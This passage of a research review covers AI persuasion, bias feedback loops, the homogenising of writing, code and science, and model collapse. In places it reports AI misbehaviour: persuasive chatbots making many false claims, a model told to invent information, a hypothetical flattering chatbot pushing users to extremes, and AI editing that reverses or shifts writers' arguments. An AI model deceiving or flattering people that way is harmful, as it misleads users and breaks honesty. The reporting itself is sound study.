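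The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied had almost no connection with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People who change their minds after such a conversation are therefore badly placed to tell whether they learned something or were misled.

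### How a small bias grows between people and a machine

Influence can also build up when people learn from a program that has learned from people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A program trained on their answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

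A new group of people judged faces on their own, then saw the program's answer and could change theirs. On their own, they had said "sad" about 50% of the time. By the last part of the experiment, they had learned the program's bias and said "sad" 61% of the time even before seeing its answer. When people learned from other people's answers instead, the bias did not grow.

Glickman and Sharot traced the program's exaggeration to noise in its training data by training copies of it on different sets of answers. In the table, the bias is the share of "sad" answers minus 50%, in percentage points.

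| Answers used for training | Correct answers (%) | Bias in the training answers | Bias in the program's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% switched to "sad" | 97 | 3 | 3 |
| Given by people | 63 | 3 | 15 |
| Random, but 53% "sad" | 50 | 3 | 50 |

When the answers are random, the faces don't help a program predict them. The program can then do no better than always saying "sad", which is right 53% of the time. As with the explanations for the cinema's closure, always giving the most likely answer makes the majority's answer the only one.

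This clearly shows that people can pick up a machine's exaggeration of a human bias. But the program was a simple image classifier with two possible answers, and the experiment did not include training a new program on the second group's judgements. Glickman and Sharot also found that people's judgement improved when they worked with an accurate program, so the loop can spread accuracy as well as error.

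### How long the changes last, and what happens outside the laboratory

A persuasive conversation has little effect on a person's life if they forget it within a week. The table shows how much of the persuasive effect remained when researchers asked people again.

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, moral judgements | Two weeks | A detectable shift |
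| Lin and colleagues, candidates | One month | About a third of the effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), policies | One month | 36–42% of the effect |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | Two months | Nearly all of the effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), policies | Five to ten months | 1.9 points of 12.9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), donations | About four and a half months | No detectable effect |

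In the longest study of opinions, the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the chatbots' lead was only 1.5 points by then. Conspiracy beliefs may have stayed lower because people rarely hear a good argument for returning to them, whereas someone who changes their mind about a tax will soon hear the other side again.

These experiments probably overstate the effect of a single conversation in ordinary life. The researchers paid people to take part, chose the subject and told the chatbot to argue for one side. In the 2026 study, a typical persuasive conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, longer than many people would choose to spend discussing policy with a chatbot. Outside the laboratory, people can end the conversation, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. However, knowing that a chatbot is trying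 to persuade them doesn't seem to protect people much. Nature Asia notes that the AI persuaded participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments even though they knew it would try.

The experiments could also understate the effect of AI, because many people talk to a chatbot every day. Nobody knows whether the effects add up. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points in the same direction, ten could shift a person's views by as much as 19 points, or by little more than 1.9 if people get used to the arguments. Conversations that pushed in different directions might cancel out. A chatbot that flatters its users would push each of them further in the direction they already leaned, so opinions could grow more extreme while the average stayed the same. A leaning that most chatbots share, such as towards the values of rich Western countries, would move many people in the same direction,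 even if no company had told its chatbot to persuade anyone.

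## How AI use affects shared language, creative work and science

Suppose the campaign to save the closed cinema holds a story competition, and Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev all enter. Without AI, they write about a ghost, a lost ring, a first date and a strike by the ushers, and the judges like only the ghost story. If all four first ask a chatbot for an idea, each may write a better story, but three of the stories may feature a ghostly projectionist, leaving readers of the anthology with less variety.

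The best-known evidence for this is Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. About a third, chosen at random, wrote unaided. The others could ask GPT-4 for either one three-sentence idea or up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI. The table shows how each AI group differed from the unaided writers. "Usefulness" means how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book.

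| Measure | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The increase in similarity is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in the unaided stories' scores. Letting writers choose from five ideas barely reduced it. Using chatbots from several companies might not help much either, since their models often give similar answers.

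AI mainly helped writers who scored low on a creativity test that asks for ten unrelated nouns. Access to five AI ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and ratings of how well written the stories were by up to 26.6%. High scorers gained almost nothing. Because AI improved the weaker stories but not the best, a publisher looking for one outstanding story may lose more from the reduced variety than it gains from the higher average. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a good reason to use AI even though the result is collectively worse.

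In *The Roles of Idea Generation and Elaboration in Human-AI Collaborative Creativity*, 263 students wrote stories with and without ChatGPT, and the assisted stories were again more original but more alike. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that ChatGPT significantly narrowed the set of ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons across five brainstorming experiments.

### How large the effect is and whether it lasts

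De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working alone. Across 61 measurements of similarity, adjusted for the relatedness of those from the same study, AI use made people's work more similar, and publication bias did not explain the result. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations, which is small. If scores for how closely each piece resembles its group's other work follow a bell curve, a random piece made with AI would score higher than a random unaided piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Another meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found small but consistent improvements in the quality of individual work when people used AI.

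Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that this effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so people may lean more on the chatbot's first few. The effect was weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip, and there was no clear difference between those tasks, writing and visual art. The analysis also found a small but significant effect outside the laboratory, for example in comparisons of published essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Only a few studies covered such settings, and most of the evidence is about text.

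People's ideas may stay more alike after they stop using AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks every day for a week. About half used ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth, and their ideas scored much higher for novelty and usefulness than the others'. On the seventh day everyone worked unaided, and the advantage in the uses-for-an-object task largely disappeared. Scores in this task added up the ratings of all a student's ideas, so some of the earlier advantage came from listing more ideas. When the students listed uses for a sponge thirty days after the experiment, the former ChatGPT users' answers had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the others, although the two groups had been level at the start.

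One explanation is that the students had learned ChatGPT's way of approaching such tasks and kept using it. But the evidence is a gap of 0.06 on one question among 61 people, so the study needs repeating. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect in the few studies that tested for one, but call this evidence preliminary.

### Changes in written and spoken language

Laboratory tasks can't show whether ordinary language has become more uniform, so researchers compare texts from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

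*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. For the historical part, the team used stories from a Reddit writing forum, local American news articles and abstracts of computer science papers. They scored each text on five features of complexity, such as the share of words that appear only once and the distance between grammatically linked words, and calculated how much the texts from each month varied. After ChatGPT's release, this variance began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections. In the abstracts, the monthly fall grew from 0.0008 to about 0.0022.

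The project's best-known figure, a 21–50% fall in variance, comes from a separate test in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. It does not measure the historical change. Across the 12 comparisons that Sourati and colleagues report in most detail, variance fell significantly in ten, fell insignificantly in one, and rose in the one where Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts. The test shows what would happen if everybody had a chatbot rewrite their work, and the effect on a real collection is smaller if only some people do.

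Vocabulary has also changed in many languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a small version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the journalists'. In English, a form of the verb "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the journalists'. The model overused verbs with this meaning in 24 of the 34 languages. Juzek then compared how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Their use rose in 26 languages and by 15.1% on average. For comparison, Juzek also tracked words that the model and journalists had used equally often, and their use fell by 4.5%.

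The changes ranged from a rise of 89% in Romanian to a fall of 33% in Persian. The news collection doesn't record where each sentence came from, so some of this variation may come from a change in which websites it covers. The average also depends on a few extreme words, and the rise is 9.9% when the top 50 words are used instead of the top 20. Juzek does not conclude that the languages are becoming more similar overall.

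A journalist can publish the word "emphasize" because a chatbot wrote it, without ever using it in conversation, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The current version covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a program had classed as unscripted. For each word, the team used a method called *synthetic control* to estimate how often people would have said it without ChatGPT. They combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, weighting them so that their combined frequency closely tracked that of the studied word before ChatGPT's release.

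In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above the estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. It rose only 9% across all podcasts and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common. "Meticulous" and "boast" have stayed popular, but "delve" fell back after mid-2024 and was eventually 15% below the estimate in science podcasts. By then the press had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. Speakers may have been avoiding it or hearing it less often.

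Yakura and colleagues also tested whether a short chat could change someone's vocabulary. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. People pick up words from one another to a similar degree.

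### What before-and-after comparisons can show

A change that follows ChatGPT's release may have another cause. Suppose "crucial" appears in 40 of every 1,000 letters to a newspaper in 2021 and in 52 in 2024. If that number had been rising by two a year for a decade, it would have reached 46 anyway. Suppose also that comparable words that ChatGPT doesn't overuse rose by four more than expected from their earlier trends, perhaps because the paper began printing longer letters. ChatGPT could then account for only two of the 12 extra letters.

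The language studies make these corrections to different degrees. Juzek uses comparison words, and found that in ten languages with longer records, many favoured words were already becoming slowly more common before 2022. Sourati and colleagues allow for the earlier trend, but they have no comparison group that AI could not have affected. If the Reddit forum attracted a narrower range of writers after 2022, that would produce the same fall in variance.

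They also tested whether the share of texts that a detection program classed as AI-written predicted later falls in variance. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories but not for news. The Reddit result is less certain than it sounds because the test used the previous 20 months of data to predict each month, which left few observations to check the predictions against. Even where the share predicted the falls, AI use may not have caused them, since a third factor could affect AI use first and variance later.

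Yakura and colleagues make the best case for a causal effect. Besides using the synthetic control, they repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had appeared in each of 28 earlier months, and found no comparable rise in the words ChatGPT uses unusually often. It is hard to think of another event in late 2022 that would lead podcasters to say "meticulous" more often. But this method estimates the effect of ChatGPT's release on speech in general, so it can't distinguish a speaker who learned the word from a chatbot from one who read it in an article or heard it from a colleague.

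### Whose style people move towards

Random assignment avoids most of these problems, and one experiment used it to show that AI-assisted writing can converge toward Western styles. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. They wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, then emailed a request to their boss for two weeks' leave as a writing exercise. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with a single key.

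With the AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. Some of the change was in their choice of topics, such as Western foods. But they also described Indian food and festivals differently, in a way Agarwal and colleagues compare to an outsider's view. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians.

The groups were small, with only 24 Indians writing unaided, so the experiment gives little evidence of how large the drift would be elsewhere. The drift is in the direction one would expect, given the Western lean in models' default answers and the American spellings in their training data. An autocomplete tool may make the problem worse than a chatbot would, because the user can't tell it to write for an Indian reader.

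### Whether the meaning survives

So far, most of the evidence about ordinary language concerns style and vocabulary. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of the field, argues that AI may also be standardising people's perspectives and ways of reasoning. Whether it does depends partly on whether chatbots change the ideas in the text they edit.

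Two large studies seem to disagree about whether AI rewriting preserves a text's meaning. In tests by Sourati and colleagues, 87% of rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original, on a scale where identical texts score 1. But Abdulhai and colleagues compared students' and chatbots' revisions of the same essays and found that the chatbots changed the meaning more than the students did, and sometimes changed the argument.

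Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies measured different things. Sourati and colleagues measured how close each text stayed to its original. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured which way the texts moved, using human revisions as the baseline. Suppose a chatbot edited 1,000 letters about the cinema and made each one slightly more favourable to further consultation. Each letter would still be very similar to its original, so the first measure would show that the meaning had survived, while the second would show that the letters had all shifted in the same direction.

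A high similarity score can also hide a large change in meaning. When Claude Haiku reversed the student's claim about whether the drawbacks of self-driving cars outweigh the benefits, it kept the sentence's subject and most of its structure. Texts written independently can also score high. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which also used numerical representations from OpenAI, stories written without AI help scored about 0.83 on average when compared with AI ideas their writers had never seen. A score of 0.95 is well above that, but the text could still have changed in important ways.

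The effect of AI editing also depends on the kind of text. Changing a few words can alter the position of an essay that takes a side, but a story about a prisoner tied to a chair can be rephrased a good deal and remain the same story. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. AI editing usually keeps the subject and the gist, but it can move many writers' arguments in the same direction.

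AI editing also removes clues about who wrote a text. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess authors' characteristics from their writing, then tested the programs on AI rewrites. For speeches in the US Congress, the score for guessing the speaker's party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.49. In many of the new errors, the programs classed Republicans' speeches as Democrats'. Some of the drop was likely because the programs had learned only from unedited texts, and a program trained on rewrites might find clues that these missed.

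### Code that looks alike but works differently

Computer code makes it easier to separate form from ideas, since two programs can use the same names and layout but solve a problem in different ways. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset.

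One small convention shows how far convergence can go. Programmers often choose a number, called a seed, so that others can reproduce a result that involves chance. Almost any number will do, but many choose 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 was about 42% when ChatGPT appeared and 92% by May 2026. Before the release it had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month, and afterwards it rose by about 1.2. (Burtch's text gives the later rate as 0.92, but in the regression that figure is the *increase* in the rate.)

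To look beyond this example, Burtch measured the distance between programs in the same contest in two ways. The first compares the words and symbols in the code, and the second uses a model trained to find code that does a similar job. In a check on artificial programs, the first measure grouped those with similar variable names, and the second grouped those that used the same method. In the table of main results, negative numbers mean that programs became more alike.

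| Comparison | Wording | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the monthly trend in average distance | −0.0017 | −0.0007 (not significant) |
| Change in the monthly trend in the number of independent ways programs differ | −0.160 | +0.044 (not significant) |
| Change among people who had competed before ChatGPT | −0.032 | −0.002 (not significant) |
| Difference in distance for each extra 10 percentage points of AI use in a contest | −0.017 | −0.009 |

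Wording clearly converged, including among experienced competitors, so an influx of beginners can't fully explain the change. Similarity increased most in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts. The choice of machine learning method did not converge.

The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is good but not conclusive. In the first row, the range of plausible values for approach runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006, which includes a fall as large as the one in wording. The second row is more reassuring because it is consistent with at most a small decline. But the last row shows a significant link between AI use and more similar approaches, about half as strong as the link with wording. Burtch estimated AI use from the style of the comments in the code, and contests with more AI use may differ in other ways.

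Burtch suggests that people's work converges in whatever they leave to the AI. A competitor who tells an assistant which method to use, but not what to call the variables, will get the assistant's usual names. This could also explain why the story experiment gave a different result. Doshi and Hauser's writers asked GPT-4 for ideas but wrote the sentences themselves, and their stories became more alike in content. If Burtch is right, people who have a chatbot polish their own ideas should lose less variety than people who ask it what to write about.

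Similarity in wording isn't always a reliable guide to similarity in ideas. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* proposes that AI can make vocabulary more diverse while making concepts more alike. If so, a researcher who counted only words would conclude that AI had increased variety.

### More scientific papers on a narrower range of topics

In science, AI seems to help individual researchers while narrowing what they study as a group. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics was about 4.6% narrower in research that used AI.

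Most of the papers predate ChatGPT, and "AI" here includes programs that classify images or predict the structure of molecules. Such tools work best where data are plentiful, so they may draw researchers towards subjects that already have large datasets and away from questions nobody has measured yet. This mechanism is different from a chatbot suggesting the same idea to everyone. The difference in output is also between people who chose to use AI and people who did not. Ambitious scientists with large teams may publish more and adopt new tools sooner, so AI probably doesn't triple a typical scientist's output.

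Research on chatbots suggests the same thing but is narrower in scope. Burtch cites a study by Gartenberg and colleagues of submissions to a major academic journal around the time language models appeared. They argue that pressure to publish may lead researchers to use AI to write more papers, with worse writing and a narrower range of topics. If they are right, the incentives are as much to blame as the technology, and a journal that accepted fewer papers from each author might get more varied work, even if researchers used the same tools.

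Scientific vocabulary has also converged. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common across more than 30,000 machine learning papers and 1,000 conference talks. This is weak evidence that the research itself has converged, since a scientist can describe an unusual experiment in ordinary words.

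### How Go players became more inventive

The board game Go provides the best evidence that AI can widen the range of what people try. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, and professionals soon had similar programs to study with. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used a strong Go program to judge the quality of each move against the alternatives, and checked whether anyone had played the move before in the same sequence.

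After superhuman Go programs appeared, professional players made better decisions. They also played new moves more often, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier players. The programs had shown that some moves teachers had discouraged for generations were strong. Players had learned most of what they knew about Go from other people, so a program that had developed its own way of playing gave them ideas that their shared tradition lacked.

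This is also a before-and-after comparison, but decades of earlier games make it unlikely that the change was part of a long trend. A more serious limitation is that newer moves do not necessarily mean more varied play. Professionals also copied openings the programs often used, such as an early corner invasion that most of them had once thought premature, so their play could depart from the past and still become more alike, at least in the first few dozen moves.

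Go also differs from most uses of a chatbot in ways that favour invention. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, so it could discover moves that people had never played. A language model learns mainly from what people have written. Go players also get quick and reliable feedback, because they lose games when their ideas are bad, and opponents can prepare for them more easily when they are predictable. Kaggle competitors get similar feedback from a public leaderboard, and they can win a prize for beating everyone else's approach. The four people who entered the cinema's story competition get no such feedback, and they may not learn that someone else had the same ghost until the anthology comes out.

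## How AI output feeds back into culture and new models

A resident asks a chatbot why the town's cinema closed, reads that streaming was to blame and repeats this on a local history website. A year later, a developer collects the page to train a new model. The training text contains one more page with this explanation, although nobody has found new evidence for it. The next resident who asks is slightly more likely to get the same answer.

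People write, models train on the writing, people reuse the models' output, and new models train on the mixture. A bias can grow with each cycle, as it did when Glickman and Sharot's classifier exaggerated people's tendency to judge faces as sad and passed that bias on to others. This loop can also correct biases if enough people keep adding what they have found out independently.

### How much of the web AI now writes

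Estimates of AI's share of online text vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) both use samples of pages of all ages from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses pages new to the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers new articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts websites whose prose is mostly machine-written.

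| Source | What it counts | Date | AI share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in any language | August 2026 | 24 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35 |
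| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | 35 |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI | Early 2026 | 50 |
| He and Govindan | English websites, mostly AI | January–July 2026 | 21 |

The two figures for English pages of all ages, 10% and 33%, are hard to reconcile, since both teams used the same archive and the same open detection program. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages the program flagged, while the other team corrected for the program's errors, but a simple correction doesn't close the gap. The program flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and on one standard test it detected 72% of AI-written English text. At those rates, 10% flagged would mean that about 13% were AI-written. For the true share to be 33%, the program would have to detect only 28% of AI-written pages. The teams also used different cutoffs and extracted the text differently,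 and the higher estimate leaves out very short pages. The true share could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

Detectors do worse on text that isn't entirely in English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that the same program caught only 36% of AI text in other languages and flagged 28.5% of pages from before 2022 that mixed English with another language. Even a small error rate matters when AI text is rare. He and Govindan give the example of a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written websites when 5% of all websites are machine-written. Even if it caught every machine-written website, about a sixth of the websites it flagged would be human-written. They reduce such errors by judging 15 pages from each website together.

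The figures for recent pages are closer to one another but also have weaknesses. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology notes, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages aren't a random sample.

Estimates of the trend also differ. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* found that AI's share of all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since then, up from 4.6 a year in the previous two years. AI's share of all pages can keep rising while its share of new articles stays level, because new pages gradually outnumber old ones. But that doesn't explain why the rise got faster. Some of the growth may be in pages that aren't articles, such as small businesses' websites.

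AI text is much more common in some parts of the web than in others. The share is 29.5% on .com addresses but about 6% on .gov and .edu. It is 27.5% on the websites with the fewest links from other well-connected sites and 11.6% on those with the most. So people may read less AI text than the totals suggest. Graphite says AI articles mostly don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. But He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and about two-thirds returned at least one mostly machine-written website in the top 20 results.

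Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the growth of AI text has changed the web's content. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, but both similarity scores were low (0.070 and 0.053, on a scale where 1 means identical). The AI pages' average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. The team found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style, but with only 33 months of data it could easily have missed a modest one.

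### Why repeated copying loses variety

Copying can reduce variety even if each model is perfectly faithful to its training text. Suppose each new model learns from n answers drawn at random from the previous model and reproduces their proportions exactly. Diversity here is the chance that two random answers differ. For the four explanations of the cinema's closure, it starts at 0.625.

Now draw two answers from the new model. There is a 1 in n chance that both copy the same training answer, in which case they match. Otherwise they copy two separate training answers, which differ as often as any two answers from the old model. On average, therefore,

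new diversity = (1 − 1/n) × old diversity

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the diversity. About 37% is left after 100 generations (0.99 to the power 100), so the cinema's diversity would be 0.23. With n = 10,000, 99% would be left after the same number of generations.

Rare items usually vanish first. An answer with share p is missing from the next sample of n answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100, an explanation found in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of disappearing in a single generation, compared with about 1 in 38,000 for one found in 10%. Sampling doesn't change a rare explanation's share on average, but once the share reaches zero, the explanation can't come back. Larger samples help only if they contain more copies of the explanation. A custom expected to appear about three times in a sample has a 5% chance of being left out, whether the sample has a thousand texts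 or a billion.

Variety disappears much faster if each model also exaggerates the most common answer. Suppose every generation answers at temperature 0.5 and the next learns from those answers. Even with unlimited samples, the share of answers blaming streaming rises from 55% to 81%, then 98%, then 99.97%. Three rounds of this exaggeration remove more variety than a hundred rounds of fair sampling with n = 100.

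Mixing in original human answers largely solves the sampling problem. If a share a of each generation's training answers comes from the original collection, the formula becomes

new diversity = (1 − 1/n) × [(1 − a)² × old diversity + (1 − (1 − a)²) × original diversity]

With n = 100 and a = 10%, diversity never falls below 95% of its original level. Even if only 1% of the mixture were original answers, about two-thirds of the original diversity would remain. But original answers do less to prevent exaggeration. With 10% original answers and a temperature of 0.5, the share of training answers that blame streaming would still rise to about 95%.

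### Model collapse in experiments

The best-known demonstration of model collapse is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. In one example, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails by the ninth generation. When the team kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models degraded much less.

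Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if developers add AI text to the human data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each time makes the error after k generations k times as large as after one. If developers keep everything, the error is instead multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

which never exceeds about 1.64. Each new batch is a smaller part of the growing collection, so it adds less and less error. Experiments with language models and image generators also showed no runaway loss when the old data stayed in.

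Keeping the old data is closer to what developers can do in practice. Common Crawl has published scans of the web since 2008, and the early ones are still available. In a 2025 position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argued that the most alarming predictions rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as developers discarding all their human data. Collapse of that kind looks unlikely, but a milder problem could remain. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a small, constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Old scans also lack what people have said or discovered since, so a developer who relied on them to avoid AI text would get a varied but dated picture of culture.

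Most of these experiments follow one model trained on its own output, whereas the web contains text from many models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided the same training data among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. After each of ten rounds, they pooled the models' output and redivided it for training. They measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model did best at first, because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models did best on average. The group of 16 started badly and improved. In single-model systems, larger models collapsed faster.

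These results suggest that competition between developers could slow model collapse, but only if their models really differ. Hodel and West gave each model separate data, while commercial developers train on much of the same web text and their chatbots often give similar answers. In the main experiment, the models also wrote the most likely continuation they could find, which exaggerates common patterns in every round. Adding 10% of original text or sampling more randomly reduced the damage, but less than using several models did.

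### Whether people come to know less

Even if a model keeps all its variety, its users can come to know less, because they decide what to look up. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2025) simulated a community whose members can either spend more to explore the whole range of ideas, including rare ones, or spend less on AI help that returns only ideas near the middle of that range. The simulation estimates public knowledge from the 100 most recent contributions.

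The simulation measures how far this estimate is from the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI help cost the same as full exploration, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was 50% cheaper. Simulated people can seek out rare ideas when they benefit from doing so, which limits the damage, but they ignore the value of their discoveries to everyone else. The model shows how cheap AI could make a community know less, but the size of the effect depends on the assumption that AI leaves out unusual ideas.

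*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a mechanism that doesn't need this assumption. In its model, a good decision combines general knowledge that everyone shares with knowledge of the particular case. Someone who works out how to repair the cinema's old projector learns about that machine, and may also post advice that helps other cinemas. If an AI agent tells each volunteer exactly what to do, fewer volunteers work out repairs themselves and they post less advice. The shared stock of knowledge could then shrink even if the agent's instructions were correct. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) says that in the worst case, useful general knowledge gradually disappears. This result is also theoretical, and it isn't clear how close any real community is to that point.

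The best measurements so far cover what chatbots offer rather than what people end up knowing. For *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models. Another model broke the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped those with the same meaning. The team then calculated the effective number of different claims, which is e raised to the power of the entropy (3.2 for the cinema's four explanations). Their baseline was the claims in up to 40 web pages from a Google search for each topic.

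The web pages had an average score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less diverse than search. (The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly gives this figure as 18.7%, which is how much more diverse search was than GPT-5.) Letting models consult search results raised their average score from about 940 to 1,600. This helped most on topics about countries that the search results covered well, such as the United States. On topics specific to other countries, the models' claims tended to match English Wikipedia better than the local-language version.

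Wright and colleagues also found that models from every family except Alibaba's Qwen generally became more varied between late 2022 and 2025. AI text spread across the web over the same period, so this is evidence against steady collapse. However, developers also changed many other things during that time.

The comparison with search pools 200 answers and up to 40 pages, but most people read one answer or open one or two pages, and a single chatbot answer might well cover more claims than a single page. The score also doesn't account for accuracy, so a model can raise it by inventing claims. That might help explain why small models scored higher than large ones, though Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves.

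### How beliefs could lock in

Narrowing is more serious if it makes a mistaken belief harder to correct. Suppose everyone in town has heard the same rumour that the council flooded the cinema, and gives it a 60% chance of being true. A chatbot trained on their posts also gives it 60%. If residents treat the chatbot as an independent second opinion, they should multiply their odds of 1.5 by 1.5, which raises their confidence to 69%. Repeating this with new chatbots, each trained on the residents' latest posts, raises it to 84%, then 96%. Their reasoning would be sound if each chatbot had separate evidence, but they are counting the same rumour each time.

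In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) formalised the loop behind this danger, simulated it with language models and looked for signs of it in real ChatGPT conversations. After OpenAI released new versions of its models, the diversity of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or different tasks, and a drop in diversity doesn't show that anyone's beliefs have become fixed. People also get evidence from outside the loop. If residents read the plumber's report that a pipe burst, their confidence in the rumour should fall, however many times the chatbot has repeated it.

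### What can restore variety

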